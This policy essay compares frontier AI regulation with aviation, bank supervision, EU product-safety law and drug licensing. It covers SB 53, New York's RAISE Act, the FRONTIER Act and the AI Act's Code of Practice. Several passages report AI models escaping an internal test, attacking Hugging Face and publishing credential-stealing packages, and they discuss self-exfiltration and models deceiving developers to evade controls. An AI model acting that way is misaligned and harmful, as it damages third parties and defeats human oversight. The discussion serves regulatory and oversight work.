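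If this classification is roughly right, developers could solve only about a third of the problems by copying what other industries do. The proportions are not exact, because the researchers did not try to list every problem. They also warn that a subject may have few entries because people understand it less well.

### Little failure data and no stable design

Critics can argue that numerical risk thresholds work in aviation and nuclear power only because engineers have long records of how parts fail, and that nothing similar exists for frontier models. No AI model has yet caused a pandemic, so analysts cannot estimate the frequency from past cases. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain cases that people chose to report, which tend to be those that attracted attention. A developer may also replace a model within months, before much evidence about it accumulates. Criminals trying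 to misuse a model also look for the weakest part of the safety system, unlike a pump that fails by accident.

Defenders of the method can answer that nuclear engineers also started without records of major accidents. In 1975, before any large American plant had suffered a meltdown, a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year. The study combined failure rates for individual parts with estimates of human error. Critics said it understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted after a valve stuck open and operators made mistakes. Although its overall probability was doubtful, the study had correctly identified small leaks and human error as more dangerous than the huge pipe breaks that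 worried regulators most.

AI researchers can build estimates from parts in the same way. They can run trials to measure how much a model helps a novice, use activity logs to see what people attempt, and ask experts about the steps that nobody can test. *Open Problems* cites work that has done this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Cyberattacks are the easiest risk to start with because they are common and testers can copy a network. For a model that deliberately evades human control, there is almost no relevant history, and experts' estimates would be little more than informed guesses.

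A precise figure can do harm because a board may trust "0.8% a year" more than "unlikely", even if both come from the same guess. A developer can reduce this danger by publishing a range and showing how the decision would change at either end. A developer that refuses to estimate the risk still accepts some level of it by releasing a model.

Aviation regulators use requirements other than numerical limits where probabilities are hard to estimate. For software, they require a stricter development process when a failure would do more damage. They generally do not ask for a failure rate, because nobody can test a program for a billion hours. The FAA also exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability rules because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. It accepts specific design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could similarly set numerical limits for common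 cyberattacks and require particular safeguards, such as strong protection for model weights, where the probabilities are mostly guesswork.

### Who sets the limit

An aircraft maker must meet the FAA's standard even if a competitor's plane is less safe. But frontier developers set their own limits and can change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

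The old thresholds did have some effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company put stricter safeguards on relevant models in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. Anthropic could apply these safeguards and still sell its models. But keeping its promise to pause could have meant losing its place among the leading developers, and it withdrew that promise.

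## Regulating the company instead of the model, as bank supervision does

Banks compete as hard as AI developers do, but government supervisors set many of the limits banks operate under and send examiners to check compliance. The examiners judge the bank as a whole rather than approving each loan. Some researchers and legislators want to govern frontier AI developers in a similar way.

### What bank examiners do

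The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, charters and supervises America's national banks. Federal law lets its examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question staff under oath. They fully examine most banks every 12 or 18 months and examine the largest ones year-round.

Bank examiners read loan files, interview managers and compare the board's reports with the underlying records. Then they grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, the quality of its loans, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market changes. The grades are confidential.

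Bank examiners can tell a bank's board to fix weak risk controls even if the bank hasn't broken a specific rule. Their agency can follow up with a formal order, a fine or the removal of an executive. The Federal Reserve went further after the unauthorised-accounts scandal at Wells Fargo. In February 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management, and it kept that limit in place for more than seven years.

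Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of features such as its size, and the rules can cover anything the company does. Regulation of medicines, by contrast, starts with each drug.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) argues that frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. Once a pill leaves the factory, its maker's actions rarely make it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A widely used AI model also needs constant attention, because people keep finding new ways to get past its safeguards.

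### How a capable model slips under a compute threshold

Early proposals for frontier AI law mostly defined their scope by the model. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and, after a late amendment, at least $100 million in computing to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no research had shown models above the computing threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold was a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

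In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. Part of its ability comes from computing power used after training, which SB 1047's threshold did not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the bill would not have covered it, even though coding skill is what makes a model useful for hacking. Other developers soon copied o1's approach.

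Counting the operations is also difficult. States would have to decide whether to count the computing used when one model writes training data for another, when a training run fails halfway and starts again, or when a model continues learning after release. If they decided differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another. Developers would also have a reason to keep models just below the threshold, and regulators would have to spend their time checking the counts.

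A law could instead apply once a model showed a dangerous ability, but a developer could then avoid regulation by not testing thoroughly.

### Why the company is a steadier target

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several risks that rules about individual models would not cover. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a highly capable agent that lacks secret biological information and the other is weak but contains it.

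A company-based law also avoids the need to define a "new model". Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a duty to report on each new one would produce either too much paperwork or large gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company report at regular intervals on any dangerous ability it has found in anything it is training, storing or using, and report again before any major decision that could add serious risk. Such a duty could cover a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview during the weeks when only the company's staff could use it.

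Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say legislators could count only spending on computing power, or combine several tests. They expect any such threshold to need fewer changes than a technical one, because only five to ten American companies work at the frontier and legislators can follow a few companies more easily than they can follow training methods.

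The paper leaves open what an entity-based law would require of companies. The options range from very weak requirements, such as publishing information, to very strict ones, such as the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo. Appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board falls in between.

### Two models and three triggers

Two hypothetical companies show how much the choice of trigger matters. One is a large firm with $30 billion in annual revenue that spends $20 billion on AI research. It releases a small but very capable model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. The other is a start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, fifteen times as many.

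The start-up could pay for its training run without having any customers. The run would take about 210 million chip-hours on chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which costs roughly $420 million at $2 an hour. Suppose salaries and experiments bring the start-up's spending that year to $700 million, all of it from investors.

| Trigger | Large firm, small model | Start-up, large model |
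|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Escapes | Caught |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Caught | Escapes |
| More than $1 billion in AI research spending | Caught | Escapes |

If the start-up grew, a research-spending test would cover it sooner than a revenue test. If it planned to spend $1.2 billion the following year, Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would cover it from January, before it had trained the next model. A test based on the previous year's revenue might not cover it for years. For example, Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product.

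A lower spending threshold of $500 million would cover both companies, but it would also cover more firms that are far from the frontier. A law could instead cover any developer that met either the computing test or the spending test. That would also cover both companies, but it would bring back the counting problems for firms that spend less than $1 billion.

### California, New York and Illinois

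California's SB 53 applies its full duties only to companies that meet both of the first two triggers. Its count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles one of the counting questions.

The start-up in the example would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one. It would have to publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or face the law's fines, which apply only to large developers. The large firm would probably have trained another model above the threshold, so the full duties would apply to it. But its framework and release reports would have to cover only its frontier models, which do not include a small model like o1-mini.

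New York's RAISE Act, in its amended form, follows California closely on who is covered but is stricter on several points.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish and follow one | Large developers must publish and follow one |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
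| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York has come closer to the bank model than any other state by putting its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large AI developers must register with the office and help pay for it, much as banks pay for their own supervision. But the act relies mainly on disclosure and does not set up regular examinations like those the department carries out at banks.

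AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same three elements in all three states' laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

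The revenue test, the audits and New York's registration all follow the entity-based idea. California's rules on whistleblowers and the risks of internal use do too, because they concern how the company behaves, but the 10^26 test does not. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this kind of mixture, in which one large model brings the company under rules about its wider conduct, as a possible intermediate step. The mixture keeps the weakness they identified in SB 1047, though in practice the threshold matters less for the biggest companies, which train many models above it.

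### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not yet passed an equivalent law, but two proposals would create one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. On 23 July they introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

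The bill puts the heaviest duties on "very large frontier developers", a tier that companies reach through higher revenue and higher spending on AI development, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. These companies would need continuing assessments from "independent verification organisations", outside bodies licensed by the government to judge whether a developer's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk. Those bodies would also examine how the company is run, because *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines an assessment to include governance policies and practices as well as the framework.

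The same text tries to stop companies from using accounting to stay below the spending threshold. It counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether the company expenses it immediately or spreads the cost over several years. But safety testing also counts, so a company just below the threshold would have a small reason to do less of it.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, license the verification organisations and receive reports of serious incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) includes among those incidents the theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on what a framework must contain,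 whereas California lets each developer set its own thresholds.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development or release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The department already halted two Anthropic models in June by stretching export law. The new power would be designed for such cases and would also cover models still in training.

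The July bill created the office that would do all this in a single line among its definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong. Under that bill, the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, so an administration that disliked the law could choose somebody unlikely to enforce it. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, which includes a new office inside the Commerce Department. Targeted News Service reported that the full text was still to follow.

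### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a rival bill on the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act. The clearest difference is that states could pass stricter laws, as Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

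### The dispute over preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has caused more argument than anything else in these bills. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that this would override a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Many AI companies and Trump administration officials wanted preemption, but the conservative Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter".

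Supporters of a single national rule say it would be cheaper to follow than fifty state rules. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of state rules has proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies. The frontier AI laws are so far a weak example, because a developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours meets both New York's ordinary deadline and California's. Compliance would cost more if states began to require different audits or count training operations differently.

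Opponents mostly object to losing state protections and getting little in return. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

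The sponsors then narrowed the clause. The July bill would displace state laws that place new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while leaving states free to protect consumers and children. Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional press releases, reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the new bill after opposing the draft. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only those three subjects, so the narrower clause still threatens the state laws that matter most for frontier risks.

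In January 2004 the Comptroller's office declared that national banks need not follow many state laws against predatory lending. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar (2019) compared national banks in states with such laws to national banks in states without them. After the change, the banks newly freed from state law sharply increased their lending with penalties for early repayment, which those laws restricted. Federal supervisors were already examining these banks, so federal supervision does not by itself make up for the loss of state rules. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress made it harder to override state consumer laws.

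Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a compromise in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. A federal law would displace state law only if it met certain conditions, including binding standards set by the government and independent checks. Even then, it would displace only state rules on the same narrow function, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and a company that followed the federal rules could still be sued under state law. This seems the most sensible arrangement, but it might not satisfy the companies, which want preemption largely so that they don't have to worry about the states.

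### Firms below the line

Any size threshold exempts some companies, so the start-up in the example could train a dangerous model and let anyone download it without California ever requiring a safety framework from it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, and say they don't have a very good answer. They would still want special rules for the largest developers, whose models would be the first to show new dangers, and a large public effort to make essential services harder to attack.

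They worry less about companies that split themselves up to stay small. Courts and regulators already know how to treat several companies under common control as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, a split would be obvious. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting affiliates' revenue.

Regulatory thresholds can also change for political reasons, as they have in banking. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, collapsed the following March after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. In its own review, the Federal Reserve said that looser rules for banks of that size had contributed to the collapse.

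### Paper compliance

A company can publish a framework, file every report on time and still take too much risk. ARI complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups called for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits in an ARI-backed letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published in September.

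The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations are a partial answer. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for having them judge whether a company's framework would be adequate if followed, because they could update their methods as the technology changed without waiting for Congress. This goes further than an annual check on whether the company did what it promised, and it could give a developer's internal auditors a firm standard to check against.

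But the verifiers would need to know what "adequate" means for a model that might help with a biological weapon, and scientists do not agree on that. They would also need to be independent of a handful of very rich customers. The under secretary would have to write rules on the verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest. ARI points out that no market for independent private checks exists yet, and wants the government to do the checks until one does.

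### A supervisor's powers

Disclosure laws use bank regulation's method of deciding which companies to cover, but omit most of a bank supervisor's powers over those companies. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its framework, but he has no examiners inside the company reading test results. He also cannot tell a board that its controls are too weak and bar the company from training a larger model until it improves them. The Federal Reserve imposed a very similar restriction on Wells Fargo.

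*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also follows the bank model in proposing that teams of federal examiners work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and systems and would review safeguards while the models were being built. They would deal only with national-security risks and stay out of business decisions. Because there are so few companies to cover, the government might need only a few hundred examiners, but it would be competing for them with employers that pay far more.

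Even examiners with strong powers may hesitate to use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but moved too slowly to make the bank fix them. The New York Fed had asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its own failures in the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. He found in 2009 that its examiners deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up.

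An AI examiner would face the same pressures but would have no agreed standard to cite. Bank examiners can measure a bank's capital against a legal minimum. An AI examiner who thought a developer's safeguards were too weak would have to persuade both the company and her own superiors, probably a few weeks before a launch worth billions of dollars.

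## The European Union's extension of product-safety law

Inspectors who check toys or lifts in the European Union usually have a written standard for deciding whether the product is safe enough, but AI examiners do not. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, extends the product-safety system to certain kinds of AI. The system works best for software with a single purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Frontier models did not fit, so legislators added separate rules for them.

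### How a toy gets its CE mark

Until the mid-1980s, European governments tried to put each product's technical details into legislation, and agreeing on them often took years. In 1985 they decided that the law would set broad safety requirements and that private standards bodies, whose experts come mostly from industry, would write the technical standards.

EU law, for instance, bans parts small enough to swallow or inhale from toys for children under three. The European toy standard turns this into a test, which a toy fails if any part fits entirely inside a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide.

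A manufacturer that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must assume that the toy meets the legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. The manufacturer can then do the pre-sale check, called a conformity assessment, itself. If it uses another method, it has to pay a "notified body", a government-approved testing organisation, to examine the toy. Either way, the manufacturer signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the toy without needing an official's approval first. National market-surveillance authorities take samples from shops and can order a recall.

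Outside checks can fail even for dangerous products. The French company PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that the law had not required TÜV to examine the implants or make surprise visits unless it had evidence that something was wrong.

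### Hiring software as a product

The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets no rules for most AI. "High-risk" systems fall between those extremes. They include programs that sort CVs, mark exams or set credit scores, and AI that keeps a product safe, as in robot-assisted surgery. The rules for these systems follow product-safety law closely.

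Under the Act, a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants will have to manage the program's risks, train it on suitable data, keep records, make sure a person can oversee it, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. The company will normally assess its own compliance, sign a declaration and add a CE mark. If it later changes the program substantially, it will need a new assessment, unless it planned and documented the change in the first assessment. The American FDA's rules on diagnostic software treat planned changes in a similar way.

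The company will also have to report serious incidents to a national authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early-warning system that lets authorities spot dangerous patterns across many users.

AI systems are much harder to test than toys. No simple physical test, like the cylinder used to check toys for small parts, can show whether a hiring program is accurate enough or whether a busy manager really oversees it. The standards bodies have to develop tests for both, and the work has been slow.

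### Models without an intended purpose

A toy maker can choose the right tests because it knows who will play with the toy. The AI Act similarly decides whether most systems are high-risk by their "intended purpose", the use the provider has in mind. But a frontier model can rank job applicants, write poems or look for weaknesses in a hospital's software, and its developer does not choose among these uses in advance.

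Legislators could have treated every general-purpose model as high-risk, but developers would then have had to assess thousands of possible uses. If legislators had regulated only finished applications, a small firm that built a hiring program on someone else's model would have had to vouch for software it could not inspect. Neither approach would have dealt well with the worst dangers, such as cyberattacks. A product's maker is supposed to consider foreseeable misuse, but whether a model counts as high-risk would have depended on its intended purpose, and no developer lists cyberattacks as an intended purpose.

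The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. Governments began discussing the gap later that year. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 caught policymakers off guard and led to a parallel set of rules.

Under those rules, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by attacking their safeguards, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

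The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that GPT-4 and similar models already qualify.

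The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it would cover the small but capable model in the earlier example, which took 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU also counts the computing used to produce artificial training data. But, as with California's threshold, computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Commission can add smaller models, though its staff must first notice them.

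National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, such as hiring software, through the EU's existing product-safety system. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, including frontier models, through a new regulator called the AI Office.

### The Code of Practice

The rules for these models are worded as broadly as the law on toys, and no technical standard explains how to meet them. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to provide this guidance. They took comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups.

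| | Toy for a small child | High-risk AI system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical detail | Long-established standard | One standard published by October 2026 | Code of Practice |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes | Yes, for requirements that a standard covers | No |
| Check before sale | Manufacturer, or a notified body | Usually the provider | The developer, with no formal conformity assessment |
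| CE mark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enforcement | National authorities | Mostly national authorities | AI Office |

The Code's safety chapter has ten commitments, which apply only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs must write a safety framework, decide what risks it will accept, and give the AI Office a report on each new model. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) credits the Code with clarifying what the Act requires.

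Commitment 8 covers responsibility inside the company and resembles the three lines model. The managers who monitor risks, such as a chief risk officer, must not also run research or product development. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, must tell the board whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk are adequate. The company must also give these people enough staff, money and information, and let employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

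The Code allows someone inside the company to give this assurance. A developer could appoint a capable auditor with direct access to the board, or give the title to someone with little time and no technical help. The AI Office would have to ask what that person had examined.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had more than two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does. The Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and says it will mainly check whether they follow the Code.

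### Did OpenAI have to report the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 AI agents involved joined the attack. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but LawAI finds it surprisingly uncertain whether the law required it to.

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents". Its only definition of that term concerns AI systems, because legislators did not change it when they added the rules on models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

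- Death or serious harm to someone's health. Nobody reported any.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face does not currently count as critical infrastructure under EU law.
- A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Nothing made public suggests one that was serious enough.
- Serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none.

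On a literal reading of the definition, OpenAI had nothing to report, even though hundreds of agents had attacked another company. A delivery robot that wrecked a parked car might meet the definition more easily.

The Commission has tried to solve this through its guidelines on general-purpose models, which also treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. One example is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the category includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, which would cover the Hugging Face case. The Code supports this reading, since its signatories promise to report serious breaches to which their models contributed, even indirectly.

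This is a sensible reading, because the reports are meant to alert regulators to dangers they could not otherwise see. EU courts consider a law's purpose as well as its wording, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the courts. The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and a company that applied the statute's definition would have a good argument that it was not negligent.

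The Act is also limited mainly to models on the EU market. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act, and that a useful report then had to describe the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the attack.

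OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report.

Borrowing from product law explains only part of this problem. California wrote SB 53 specifically for frontier AI, and its definition of a reportable incident may be worse. According to LawAI, a developer has to report stolen weights or a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. Both laws are written as if serious incidents leave visible damage, but the most useful warning may come from a model's escape that happened to hurt nobody.

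LawAI wants the AI Office to state clearly that attacks by models count as reportable incidents, as do near misses that reveal a materially higher risk. It also suggests shielding companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation does. Under the Code, a report is already not an admission of wrongdoing. Stronger protection would probably produce more reports, but the AI Office would need to make an exception for reckless behaviour.

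### Did the Act copy Microsoft?

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, believes that companies write the first draft of AI law and governments copy it. His main example in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026), a conference presentation, is Microsoft, where a committee of about 40 senior staff drew up the company's AI principles in 2018. Microsoft then wrote internal rules, created an office to apply them and began reviewing sensitive uses, and it has handled more than 900 submissions for review. Gadinis argues that the AI Act "largely reproduces" this structure of rules, decisions and monitoring.

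The dates do not support Gadinis's claim about high-risk systems. Conformity assessment, the CE mark and market surveillance had been part of European law for decades before Microsoft had a committee on AI. He says the annual updates to Microsoft's internal standard began in 2022, a year after the Commission proposed the Act. Any system of regulation also needs rules, decisions and monitoring, so finding all three in both places is weak evidence of copying.

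Microsoft may still have influenced the principles behind the Act. Its commitments to fairness, transparency and accountability resemble those of the expert group that advised the Commission in 2019, and some of the group's members came from technology companies. But many universities, governments and campaign groups were publishing similar principles at the time.

The law also influenced companies. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) describes a governance framework that researchers developed with firms that use AI or advise on it. The researchers checked each part against the EU's draft law, partly because they expected other regions to adopt compatible rules.

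Gadinis is much more convincing about frontier models. Developers were publishing safety frameworks well before the Code committed its signatories to doing so. The Code's reports on new models also resemble the "system cards" developers already published. Here European experts took company practices, made them more detailed and gave a regulator the power to ask about them.

Commitment 8 of the Code asked developers to do something common in banking but apparently rare at AI companies. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers' existing assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with their safety frameworks.

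### The AI Office starts asking questions

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

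The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered security, safety and copyright.

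On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order". He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face and Anthropic over its models' intrusions into outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office thought these were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

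Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape onto the internet hardly fits that phrase, which the Act defines as the deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose. The old product-law concept of intended purpose therefore causes trouble here too. The Commission has a better argument that the Act covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

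The Commission has announced no fine or recall so far. Its investigation could still change how developers test their models, because companies can also be fined for giving misleading answers. The outcome will depend partly on whether the AI Office has enough people who can recognize a testing environment that only looks secure.

### The borrowed rules arrive late

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators blamed late standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected.

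The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the technical details in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that they had published only one harmonised standard by then, on how AI providers should manage quality.

The amendment also narrowed the rules. AI now counts as a product's "safety component" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not qualify. Legislators also moved machinery out of the group of products directly subject to the high-risk rules, because the AI Act overlapped with existing machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and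 says that the EU mostly gave itself more time.

These delays do not affect the duties on frontier developers. Legislators wrote new rules for general-purpose models, and those are already in force. The rules they took from product-safety law are on hold until the supporting standards are finished. The revised Product Liability Directive will apply to software makers before then.

The Commission has not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models and points developers to the Code instead. Developers who followed a standard would get the same presumption of conformity that toy makers have. The standards for hiring software are still unfinished after more than three years, and a standard for general-purpose models would also require engineers to agree on how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

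## Licensing before release, on the model of drugs and nuclear reactors

European law lets a developer release a frontier model without permission, although the AI Office can restrict it later. Under licensing, a company needs an authority's approval before it can release a product or begin an activity. The United States licenses medicines and nuclear reactors, and several American politicians want to license frontier AI too.

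### How a drug gets approved

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling if the agency did not object in time. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, nearly all outside the United States. Companies must now wait for approval and prove that a drug is both safe and effective.

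The burden of proof is on the manufacturer. If the evidence is unclear, the FDA can refuse approval without having to show that the drug is dangerous. The FTC, by contrast, has to prove that a company broke the law.

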